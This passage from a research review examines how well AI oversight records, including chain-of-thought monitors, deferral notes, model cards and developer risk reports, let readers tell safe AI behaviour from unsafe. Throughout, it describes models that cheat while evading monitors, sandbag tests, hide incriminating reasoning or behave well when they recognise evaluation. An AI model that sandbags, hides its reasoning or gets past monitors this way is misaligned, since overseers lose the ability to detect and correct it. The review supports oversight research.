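Chen and colleagues conclude that detail shifts the criterion and leaves sensitivity intact. The pooled results for unlabelled reviews fit this, since c fell from −0.94 to −1.58 while d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.68. The case is weaker for Qwen, because its hit rate was already at or near 100% and had no room to rise, so the reported rates imply that its d′ fell from about 2.2 to about 0.7. The reasons overseers gave are better evidence that they still recognised the errors. Still, if Qwen rejects nearly all wrong recommendations and 96% of correct ones, a company that sees only its verdicts would learn almost nothing from a rejection.

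The shift can do more harm than good. Chen and colleagues calculate that if half of all recommendations are wrong, moving from no account to a detailed one is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm. If only 1% are wrong, and the rates of missed errors and false alarms stay the same, a missed error must be roughly 1,500 times as harmful.

The screen always showed a review that exposed the error, so the experiment shows that a detailed account didn't make these overseers ignore evidence they could see. It didn't test whether such an account can hide an error that the rest of the record doesn't reveal, which is probably more worrying for an auditor.

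AI monitors often differ in criterion. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of monitors for AI misbehavior, found that those with fewer misses generally raised more false alarms. This may also explain part of Xu's results. On hidden leaks, Llama-3.1-8B approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the correct replies. Several of the worst monitors kept giving nearly the same verdict on everything even as the leaks became visible. Such a monitor scores about 50% no matter how well it can spot a value of the wrong kind. Telling a monitor what counts as a leak could then help by correcting its criterion as much as by directing its attention.

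### Whether the record or the reader is at fault

Xu's monitors missed many visible leaks, whereas the overseers in the restaurant study caught nearly every error. These results are consistent because the overseers had much better instructions. Their prompt included the requirements, a warning that the assistant was sometimes wrong, and an instruction to verify its claims against the evidence. Whenever a recommendation was wrong, one of the reviews contradicted it. These conditions resemble Xu's tests with both extra information and a rule, in which monitors scored 90% or more.

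The experiments also support different conclusions about records. Xu controls how much information the records contain, so every point lost on hidden leaks is due to the record, and every point lost on visible leaks is due to the reader. Chen and colleagues varied an account that barely distinguished right recommendations from wrong ones, because it used the same templates to defend both, so any effect on the verdicts came from how overseers reacted to the account. A field that is worthless as evidence can still make readers reject good work, so records are worth testing with and without such fields.

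Researchers can also keep the same reader and change the record. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied software that describes an AI model's internal state in plain English. An AI monitor had to pick the true account of a conversation from several similar false ones. A score of 0% matched the monitor's performance with shuffled evidence, and 100% meant a perfect ranking. The monitor scored 12% for one model and about 25% for another when it used the descriptions, but between 92% and 100% when it used the conversation transcript. The transcript scores show that the monitor could do the task, so most of the loss was due to the descriptions.

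A model can also fail to use information that it has internally represented. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked language models whether people or AI had written various German texts. Simple classifiers applied to a model's internal state could often identify the AI-written texts, but the model's own answers separated the two groups poorly and often ranked human texts as more likely to be AI-written. The study used ordinary texts, not oversight records, but a monitor could fail in the same way. A tester who saw only the monitor's answers might then wrongly conclude that the record lacked the information.

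When nobody knows how much information the records contain, it is harder to tell whether a failure is due to the records or their readers. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human auditors who read full transcripts of AI safety research did not separate sabotaged from honest work significantly better than chance. The auditors' AUROC, the probability that a sabotaged project receives a higher suspicion score than an honest one, was 0.588 (95% interval 0.37 to 0.77), where 0.5 is chance. The transcripts may have contained too little evidence, or the auditors may have overlooked it. If another reader did well on the same transcripts, that would show that the evidence was there, but another failure wouldn't show that it was missing.

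## Experiments on the reasons AI systems write for their own decisions

A written reason can help a reader tell cases apart only if it changes with the case. Suppose a bank's AI model holds a payment for a person to review and writes that "further review is needed due to the complexity of the situation". That explanation would fit any payment the model held, so the reviewer learns nothing from it about this one.

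The example comes from *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026), in which two researchers at the bank Santander measured how often a model writes notes like this.

### Deferral notes that would fit any case

The model, Llama 3.1 70B, decided 300 invented banking cases at a time, such as credit applications and fraud alerts. Each case had a risk score, a score for how complete the file was, an amount, and sometimes regulatory flags, such as one for money laundering. The model could approve, approve with conditions, escalate, defer or decline. The study scored the written reasons only for deferrals.

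In one arrangement, the model received the bank's policy as text and applied it alone. In the other, software also enforced parts of the policy. It decided clear-cut cases by fixed rules, such as deferring every case with a completeness score below 0.15, and wrote the notes for those cases from templates. The software also sent back reasons that were too short or repetitive, drew up the candidate decisions before the model chose one, and hid the random seed from the model until it had chosen.

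A checklist of words and features gave each note three scores from 0 to 1, for how specific it was, how well it explained the delay, and whether it included what would resolve the case. A note counted as vacuous if its score for specificity or explanation was below 0.3. The information score is the geometric mean of a note's three scores, averaged over all the notes.

| | Policy as text only | Text plus software |
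|---|---|---|
| Vacuous notes | 27.3% | 7.4% |
| Vacuous notes, model-written only | 27.3% | about 41% |
| Information score | 0.298 | 0.766 |
| Correct decisions | 42.2% | 90.9% |

The software's headline 73% reduction in vacuous notes comes entirely from adding template notes to the count, as de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González acknowledge. The second row shows that the model's own notes did not improve.

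They also gave every template note a perfect 1.0 on all three scores without applying the checklist, reasoning that templates cite exact figures and thresholds. The one template deferral that the paper prints in full would get 0.70 for specificity under the checklist, because it names no regulatory flag, counterparty, jurisdiction or amount. Its overall information score would be between about 0.7 and 0.85, depending on how strictly one matches its phrases to the list. If the other templates are similar, the average of 0.766 would drop to around 0.6. That is still about twice the score for text alone, so there would still be a gain in information, though a smaller one than the perfect scores suggest. Applying the checklist would not change whether this particular note counts as vacuous.

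The numbers are also uncertain. A rate of 27.3% is consistent with 3 vacuous notes out of 11, and the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 51 percentage points to a rise of 6. The rate fell significantly only in a separate condition with missing information. The published figures are also inconsistent with each other. If 41% of model-written notes and 7.4% of all notes were vacuous, about 82% of the notes were templates. If each template got a perfect score, the information score would have to be at least 0.82. The split between the two kinds of note is therefore only approximate.

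The checklist is a bigger problem, because it can pass vacuous notes and fail informative ones. One vacuous note from the experiment mentions complexity, "risk factors" and a possible need for more information. It scored 0.25 for specificity. Adding the word "specifically" would have raised its score by 0.10, enough to pass, without helping the reviewer. A template for declined payments gives the risk score, the limit it exceeded and the sanctions flag in 15 words. The checklist would give that note 0.10 for explanation, so it would count as vacuous if it were a deferral, although a reviewer could see exactly why the software had acted.

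More informative notes also didn't mean better decisions. When the researchers removed information from the case files, the information score under the software rose to 0.852, while correct decisions fell from 90.9% to 38.8%. A supervisor who read only the notes would have thought the system was improving. The researchers had fixed the correct answers before removing the information, so some of the deferrals counted as wrong may have been sensible. The study measured what the notes contained but didn't compare notes for right decisions with notes for wrong ones, so it didn't measure discrimination.

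A more direct test of whether a note would fit any case is to give a reader the note and five case files and ask which file it belongs to. With the note about "the complexity of the situation", the reader would pick the right file about one time in five.

### Measuring monitorability

Many AI models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer or act. This text, called a chain of thought, is much longer than a deferral note, and AI monitors check it for signs of misbehavior. Monitorability is how well a reader can predict a property of the model's behavior from the reasoning, such as whether the model cheated on a task. If the property is whether the case was unsafe, monitorability is the same as discrimination, measured with a particular reader.

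Guan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a widely used measure in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). In its basic form, as given by Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, it is

g-mean² = hit rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)

The g-mean is the geometric mean of the hit rate and the share of negative cases correctly passed. Balanced accuracy is the ordinary average of the same two numbers, but the two measures treat a lopsided reader very differently:

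| Reader | Hit rate | Correctly passed | Balanced accuracy | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses field B from the earlier example | 60% | 95% | 77.5% | 57% |
| Flags half of the cases at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Flags 90% of the cases at random | 90% | 10% | 50% | 9% |
| Flags everything | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

Guessing always gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, but it can give a g-mean² anywhere from 0% to 25%. A g-mean² of 20% could therefore come from random flagging, or from a cautious reader who catches 20% of the bad cases and never raises a false alarm. A detailed account of checking can shift an overseer's decision criterion, as in the restaurant experiment, so it could change g-mean² without changing how well the overseer tells good cases from bad ones. Reporting the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately avoids this problem.

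Total variation distance (TV) also limits g-mean². A product of two numbers can't exceed the square of their average, so g-mean² is at most (1/2 + TV/2)², which is 60% for field B.

### Finding out whether a hint changed the answer

Many monitorability tests get their ground truth by comparing runs. Xiong and colleagues, for example, ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a misleading hint, such as a claim that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. A monitor then reads the model's reasoning and judges whether the hint influenced the answer.

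Suppose the model answers B in 10% of runs without the hint and 50% with it. The hint accounts for 40 of those 50 percentage points, or 80% of the B answers given with the hint, though nobody knows which ones. If the monitor flags 60% of the hinted B answers, its adjusted hit rate is 60%/80%, or 75%. Suppose it also correctly passes all the runs without a hint and 81% of the hinted runs that ended in another answer. The geometric mean of those two rates is 90%, so the final score is 0.75 × 0.90, or 67.5%.

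This method becomes unreliable when the hint has little effect. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately giving wrong answers. Late in one training run, the instruction to sandbag had almost stopped working, and most of the problems still in the calculation were ones where chance had produced a few more wrong answers. The monitor found no sandbagging in the reasoning, and the formula for the monitorability score counted that as a miss. Monitorability therefore appeared to fall, as if the model were learning to hide what it was doing.

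Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the runs on each problem to decide whether the instruction had an effect, and the other 40% to calculate the score. They don't report a result if fewer than 10% of the problems qualify. Under this rule, the apparent fall disappears because there is too little sandbagging left to measure.

Another approach takes less work and needs no such comparison. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) have an AI model rate whether a person could follow the reasoning (legibility) and whether the reasoning contains everything needed to reach the output (coverage). Several leading models scored highly. These ratings measure something close to completeness, and Emmons and colleagues recommend adding tests with models that try to evade the monitor.

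### How training changes what reasoning reveals

Training can change monitorability even when nobody intends it to. Xiong and colleagues trained two small models with rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. In the first 300 training steps, the best g-mean² rose by between 0.06 and 0.17, depending on the training data. Over the next 500 steps, it changed by between −0.04 and +0.09. Training on following instructions helped most consistently. Getting better at the tasks did not reliably make a model easier to monitor.

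Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried to increase it on purpose. Their method resembles the test with five case files. The model produces several chains of thought and answers for the same prompt, and each chain gets the score

(1 / length of answer) × log(P(answer given its own chain) / average P(answer given each chain))

If an answer has a probability of 80% after its own chain and 20% on average across all the chains, the ratio is 4 and the score is positive. A chain that fits every answer equally well scores zero. Training rewards higher scores and concentrates on the least informative chains. It also limits how much the answers that follow from a given chain can change, which discourages the model from inventing a private code.

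The experiment that comes closest to measuring how well records separate safe cases from unsafe ones used a model that Anwar and colleagues had trained to cheat on programming tasks while evading a monitor. Hidden tests showed which solutions were cheats, so the ground truth didn't depend on the model's written reasoning.

| Model | Cheats flagged | Other solutions flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
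| Trained to evade the monitor | 1.4% | 2.9% | 49% |
| Retrained without the limit | 54.5% | 20.1% | 67% |
| Retrained with the limit | 37.4% | 3.9% | 67% |

The reasoning was useless to this monitor before retraining and informative afterwards, although the monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheats in the version with few false alarms. Longer reasoning explains little of the gain. When Anwar and colleagues rewarded length alone, the monitor caught only 3.9% of cheats.

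Pressure to cut costs can also make a model's written reasoning worse. In another experiment, training a model to shorten its reasoning lowered its average rating for legibility and coverage from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Retraining recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length.

### Why newer models may be harder to monitor

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, examines two abilities that could make a model's written reasoning less useful. A model that can solve problems without writing any reasoning may leave no trace of how it reached a harmful decision, and one that can control what its written reasoning contains could leave out incriminating details.

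Models that predict text better after their initial training are also better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some changes to model architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Wang and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. They call the two abilities imperfect proxies, and neither measures how well the reasoning distinguishes safe cases from unsafe ones. For example, a model that could solve a problem without written reasoning might still write down everything a monitor needs.

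The evidence on models' control of their reasoning is mixed. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning, and that control fell quickly with more training after the initial stage. The November result suggests the effect depends on the kind of training. The link between better text prediction and unwritten reasoning has more support, including the evidence collected in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026).

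The UK AI Security Institute's tests also suggest that visible reasoning is becoming less reliable as a record. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than expected.

Monitoring may still be possible without written reasoning. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared models that reason in words with models that reason in internal numerical states. In their tests of whether a model relied on a hint, how well the model could be monitored depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether it reasoned in words. This is more encouraging for a developer with that access than for an outside auditor who can read only the text.

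### Faithful reasons and reasons that discriminate

A written reason is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its decision. An unfaithful reason can still help tell safe cases from unsafe ones. Guan and colleagues give a harmless example of an omission, in which a model multiplies two long numbers without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that can fill in the missing step can still follow the reasoning.

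Even a false reason can be useful evidence. A lending model might improperly reject some applicants because of their postcode and always write "income could not be verified" when it does so. If it rarely writes this in other cases, the phrase has a high likelihood ratio for improper rejection, and an auditor who has compared the notes with known cases can use it to find the improper rejections.

Experiments by Xiong and colleagues suggest that, in practice, monitorability can improve without answers depending more on the reasoning. The researchers tested this dependence by altering the conclusion of a chain of thought and checking whether the answer changed with it. They attribute the gains in monitorability mainly to more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt.

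The reverse happens when a model makes an honest mistake. An agent that misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong branches of a code repository may write that it is deleting the branches the user specified. It would write the same thing if it had read the instruction correctly. The reason faithfully describes what the agent was trying to do in both cases, but a reader can't tell the mistake from the correct deletion without seeing the instruction and the branch names.

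Guan and colleagues argue that developers should aim for monitorability because complete faithfulness is stricter than necessary and may be impossible to measure. This makes sense for catching misbehavior, as long as someone repeats the test whenever the model changes. The lending model's false phrase would stop being useful as soon as a new version used a different one. But a rejected applicant who wants to appeal needs the real reason, and an auditor can spot improper rejections without learning it.

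## What studies of model cards and system cards show

Developers publish one card per model, so researchers have far fewer cards to compare than log entries. They also rarely know for certain which models are unsafe. Most research on cards therefore counts what the cards contain.

### Three surveys of model cards

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest count, covering the 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face, a leading website for sharing AI models, in October 2022. Only 32,111 had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. An automated keyword search found a section on training in 74.3% of the cards, on limitations in 17.4% and on evaluation in 15.4%.

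These data predate ChatGPT, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest, but the stock wording is more relevant today. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, for instance that the model was not intended for production. If half of the models with a limitations section were unsafe, a reader who judged safety only by whether there was a disclaimer would have a balanced accuracy of at most 61%, because so few of these sections lack one. Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 came from model-building software and matched its template exactly.

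Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Weekly downloads of these models then rose moderately compared with 92 similar models. The models had not changed, so users were apparently responding to the documentation. Cards that don't distinguish safe models from unsafe ones are therefore a concern, because a card may make people more willing to use a model whether or not it is safe.

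In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) rated how thoroughly 100 Hugging Face cards covered 11 topics, marking each topic as "detailed", "mentioned only" or "absent". More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, while about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially. Across all the documents they studied, developers used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information.

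They then built a scorecard that gives 45% of its weight to safety evaluation and critical risks. Three AI models searched the public documents on 50 models and voted on how complete each item was. Leading developers such as xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, and most others scored below 60%. The 50 models lost the most points for gaps on deceptive behavior, a combined 148 of a possible 200.

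Mamirov and colleagues measured how complete the cards are, so a high score doesn't mean that a model is safe. A card reporting that a model deceived its testers in 40% of trials would get the same full marks for deception as a card reporting 1%. The voting also makes the completeness scores somewhat uncertain. Mamirov and colleagues validated the method by running it on several kinds of model, which is a weaker check than comparing its ratings with human ones.

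The most recent of the three surveys is in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, the position paper that proposes a safety card. It covers the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, of which 498 had a card. The researchers searched for safety keywords, using a list of risks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They found words about information security for 288 models, about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks for 256, and about harmful bias for 183. A keyword search can't distinguish a card where the developer reports a test for chemical weapons risks from one where the developer admits that nobody ran such a test.

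| Survey | Sample | Method | Cards with safety content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards, 2022 | Keyword search for sections | 17.4% (limitations) |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards | Rating on three levels | About 65% (safety evaluation) |
| *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* | 500 most downloaded models, 2026 | Keyword search for risks | 75.2% (safety-specific fields) |

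The surveys counted different things, and popular models already had fuller cards in 2022, when 39% of the top 100 had a limitations section, so the last column doesn't establish a trend.

### Safety wording that follows the developer

The position paper found that safety wording depends more on the developer than on the model's popularity or technical characteristics. Cards from Meta and Google contained many safety keywords, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. When software grouped cards with similar text, several groups corresponded to particular developers. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of keywords.

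The paper's regressions test popularity but not technical characteristics such as size, so its claim about those characteristics has less support. The result on popularity doesn't contradict Liang and colleagues, because they compared the top 100 models with everything on the site, while the position paper looked for differences only within the top 500.

If a developer uses nearly the same safety wording for all its models, the wording can't help a reader tell that developer's safe models from its unsafe ones, though it could still help across developers. Suppose developer A has 100 models with long safety sections, 10 of them unsafe, and developer B has 100 models with short ones, 30 of them unsafe. A reader who flags every model with a short section catches 75% of the unsafe models and wrongly flags 44% of the safe ones. Flagging all of developer B's models by name would give the same result.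 Within either developer's models, the reader's balanced accuracy would be 50%.

Similar safety wording is a reason to suspect that cards discriminate weakly between models, but it doesn't measure how well they discriminate. Real cards also contain test results and descriptions of training, which may differ between two models even when the safety wording doesn't. According to the position paper, many safety sections consist of general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing a test or an observed failure. Such warnings apply to practically any language model.

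None of the three surveys compared the cards with independently measured behavior. A researcher could run the same safety tests on several models from each developer and ask readers to predict the results from the cards alone, following the same rules as any other test with known safe and unsafe cases. Comparing models from the same developer would show whether the cards help readers make better predictions than they could from the developer's name.

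### Vendor forms and the people who buy from them

City and county governments in the US rely partly on a similar document when they buy AI systems. The GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies, asks vendors to fill in an AI FactSheet, which has 23 open-ended questions about what the product does, how the vendor trained it and how well it performs. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues studied 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

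Two researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3 for how much they disclosed. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 forms got full marks on this. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score. One vendor wrote only that its data came from "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet". On performance, 21 or 22 forms gave no results (the paper gives both figures), and most of those named a measure without giving a number. Some vendors gave a number without the data behind it, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing".

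Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that vague answers on the forms limit comparison between products, and that agencies often fall back on general security and quality certificates. A buyer could use the forms to tell a building-permit review tool from a chatbot for residents, but would struggle to tell a good permit tool from a bad one. The researchers didn't test this by giving buyers the forms for products known to be good or bad. Their evidence comes from expert scoring and interviews, so it doesn't measure how often buyers would judge correctly.

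The vendors' incentives help explain the vagueness. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable registry, and several vendors saw the forms as a way to attract customers. A vendor who reported 82% accuracy on difficult public data might look worse in the registry than a competitor who claimed "high accuracy". The coalition's review mainly checks whether a form is complete, so it would not penalise the competitor for being vague.

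The forms worked better for starting conversations. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through mandatory human review. A buyer learns little from that, but can then ask who does the reviewing and what they look for. An agency official recalled a vendor giving an imperfect answer because it trusted that the question wasn't a trap. In both cases the useful information comes from the conversation that follows, so an auditor who wants to know what buyers can learn should test the form together with the answers to follow-up questions.

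### The dispute over the Claude 4 system card

System cards for leading models are much longer and contain many test results, so stock wording is less of a problem. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude 4 ran to 120 pages and included an assessment of whether the model had hidden goals or deceived its users. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asked whether the card would have looked any different if the model had been deceptive.

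According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic ran the same tests on many versions of a model saved during training and used the results to guide further training. It presumably stopped when the model passed enough of them. Any model released this way will have passed most of its tests, so the passes are weaker evidence that it is safe.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a sound model passes a set of tests 90% of the time and a deceptive one passes 10% of the time. On a single attempt, the sound model is nine times as likely to pass. If the developer instead tests up to ten snapshots and releases the first that passes, a sound model will almost certainly pass at least once, but a deceptive one has a 65% chance of doing so. The sound model is then only about 1.5 times as likely to pass. This calculation treats the attempts as independent. Real snapshots resemble each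 other, which makes a lucky pass less likely, but training on the test results could make a misleading pass more likely.

An unsafe model could pass the tests if it recognised them and behaved well until its release, or if it had learned to behave only in the particular situations tested. Anthropic checked whether Claude recognised tests mainly by counting its unprompted remarks that a scenario seemed unreal, a weak method for reasons discussed earlier. The card also reported that Claude Opus 4 was worse than some generally weaker models at hiding bad behaviour. That could mean the model lacked the skill or that it was hiding that skill.

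nostalgebraist didn't think that Opus 4 was actually deceptive, but said that little of this confidence came from the card. Much of it came from using the model, and from trusting that Anthropic had seen more than it had published.

People who had worked on the assessment gave three main replies. The first was that they could compare the model with similar earlier models and early snapshots of Claude 4, which they had also tested. They expected that a deceptive model would have slipped up at some stage, perhaps by misbehaving only in the most realistic tests.

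They also rejected nostalgebraist's description of the stopping rule, saying they had continued until they were reasonably confident that no remaining problem was serious enough to delay the launch. If they had used one test's results heavily in training, they gave more weight to other tests. They accepted that the description fit some ordinary behaviors, such as refusing harmful requests, but said they had not trained the model against a fixed set of tests for faking good behavior. One of them conceded that the same problem can recur even if the tests change, because a developer could keep going until its best testers no longer found anything.

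Finally, the assessment was meant to show readers the testers' findings, including potentially worrying ones. It was not meant as a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument for releasing Opus 4 relied on its limited capabilities, since Anthropic believed the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. One of the card's contributors also doubted that the model could fake good behavior without leaving signs in its written reasoning.

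The first reply matters most for telling safe models from unsafe ones, because it gives a reason why a deceptive model would have produced different results. But the earlier models were not known to be deceptive, so they can't show what the tests would find in a model that was. The comparison also depends on a deceptive model making mistakes early on, which is plausible for Opus 4 but less so for a more capable successor. Many of the checks that reassured the testers were informal and were left out of the card, so outside readers couldn't assess them.

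The second reply reduces the selection problem but doesn't remove it, because the testers, as they acknowledged, did not strictly separate the tests used in training from those used for the final judgment. The third corrects what Anthropic was claiming but leaves nostalgebraist's question about the card itself largely unanswered. One contributor said they worried about the same issue and didn't think their methods were fully robust to it.

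METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, reached a similar position when it reviewed a later Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by the same model, Opus 4. METR (2025) thought that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a significant amount of misaligned reasoning without the tests making this obvious, but considered this unlikely because of experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited capabilities. Anthropic's staff had given much the same reasons.

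### A safety case built on what a model can't do

If the reassurance comes from limited capabilities, the evidence about capabilities has to be good. Google DeepMind made an argument of this kind for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model needs both the stealth of a top human expert and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances and how to act on them.
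2. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on tests of these abilities, so it lacks at least one of them.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports the findings of six outside reviewers who spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months. For each claim, they asked whether the evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false.

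The reviewers found that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model doesn't reliably show expert stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in real use. They reached the same verdicts on situational awareness. Deployment decisions depend on the broader claims about real use, which had only weak support.

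DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The failures alone therefore don't show that the model lacked the abilities being tested. DeepMind could reply that a model needs situational awareness to sandbag, but this helps only if the model couldn't also sandbag the tests of situational awareness.

Barrett and colleagues chose not to publish these comparisons as numerical likelihood ratios because the judgments were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence valued the exercise as a discipline but did not find its results directly useful. So a careful team with four person-months for the work could not quantify how well this document would distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one.

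The reviewers also challenged the first step. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Neither incident required stealth, only access to an important system and a failure of the usual controls. CrowdStrike is the stronger example because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were accidents, but a scheming model might pass off sabotage as a similar mistake.

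The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, an approach they recommend to counter the bias of people who write their own safety cases. In signal detection terms, they used a decision criterion that favored judging the system unsafe. They reviewed only one safety case, so their review cannot show how many faults they would have found in an equally detailed one for a system known to be safe. They suggest that the gaps reflect the current state of the field, so they would probably have found many of the same gaps in the safe system's case.

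### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has given METR unpublished material to compare with the reports, an advantage the DeepMind reviewers lacked. METR's reviews come closest so far to checking a developer's safety documents against independent knowledge.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It pointed to some minor misaligned behaviors that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there were others. The behaviors it pointed to are confirmed misses, which are rare in the literature on safety documents. We can't use them to calculate what share of misaligned behaviors the assessment caught, because nobody knows how many there were.

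The next review, in May, concerned the risk of AI automating research and development. In a February report, Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a resulting catastrophe was very low, partly based on a survey about how people used its models. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and thought the survey provided little evidence in any case. METR agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

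Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a much more explicit argument than the Claude 4 card did. It claims, among other things, that unnoticed severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, based partly on experience with earlier models and with training processes that Anthropic deliberately designed to be adversarial. If those processes produce models with known hidden faults, the models could serve as the seeded cases that were missing in 2025. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

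The same report covers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause.

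The public report described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

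The public sentence accurately summarized the central estimate, but it would have been just as accurate if the factor had been 1.2. It showed only which side of a threshold the estimate was on, like a log that stores "escalated" instead of a risk score. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. News coverage such as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was going twice as fast, and readers could not tell how close the estimate was to two.

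In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two versions of the same report thus left different impressions of Anthropic, and only readers with private access could see the difference.

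Most people still can't check METR's reasoning. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to the review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and list what it couldn't discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

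The terms of a review also affect how much weight a favorable one deserves. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined another part of the August report for METR, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, a company that could block unwelcome reviews would create the same selection problem as one that releases the first snapshot to pass its tests.

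In its reviews of October 2025 and of March, May and November 2026, METR agreed that the risk was low or very low. It may well be right, but it has not yet reviewed a report on a model that turned out to be catastrophically dangerous, so nobody can calculate how often its overall verdicts would identify such a model. Its more specific findings, such as the miscounted answer and the missed behaviors, are better evidence that its reviews can detect problems.

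### Documents as part of safety work

Even a card that perfectly distinguished safe models from unsafe ones would prevent no harm if the people who decide on a release ignored it. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue from the history of industrial disasters that documents do very little on their own, and become valuable when an organisation uses them to work through its requirements, tests, release decisions and responses to accidents.

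At Silicon Valley Bank, for example, the risk department ran a stress test that showed how vulnerable the bank was to rising interest rates. The bank then changed the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, as interest rates rose, it sold bonds at a loss, which set off a run on its deposits, and it collapsed. The original test had identified the real danger, and the bank's mistake was how it responded to the result.

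Documents can also do harm. Kroll and colleagues describe symbolic compliance, in which an organisation produces the paperwork others expect without reducing any risk. They warn that a large amount of irrelevant or incorrect documentation can be worse than none. The downloads that followed the new Hugging Face cards suggest one way this could happen, if users take a card's existence as a sign of quality.

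One remedy is to decide in advance what will happen after a bad result. Large internet companies often give a service an "error budget", a set amount of allowed downtime. If the service exceeds it, the team delays new features. Managers can usually override the delay, but companies deliberately make this difficult. A system card could work similarly if the developer committed beforehand to postponing a release whenever a particular test result exceeded a stated limit. A bad result would then be harder to explain away. But the developer would also have a stronger motive to train the model until it passed, so the test would need fresh cases each time.

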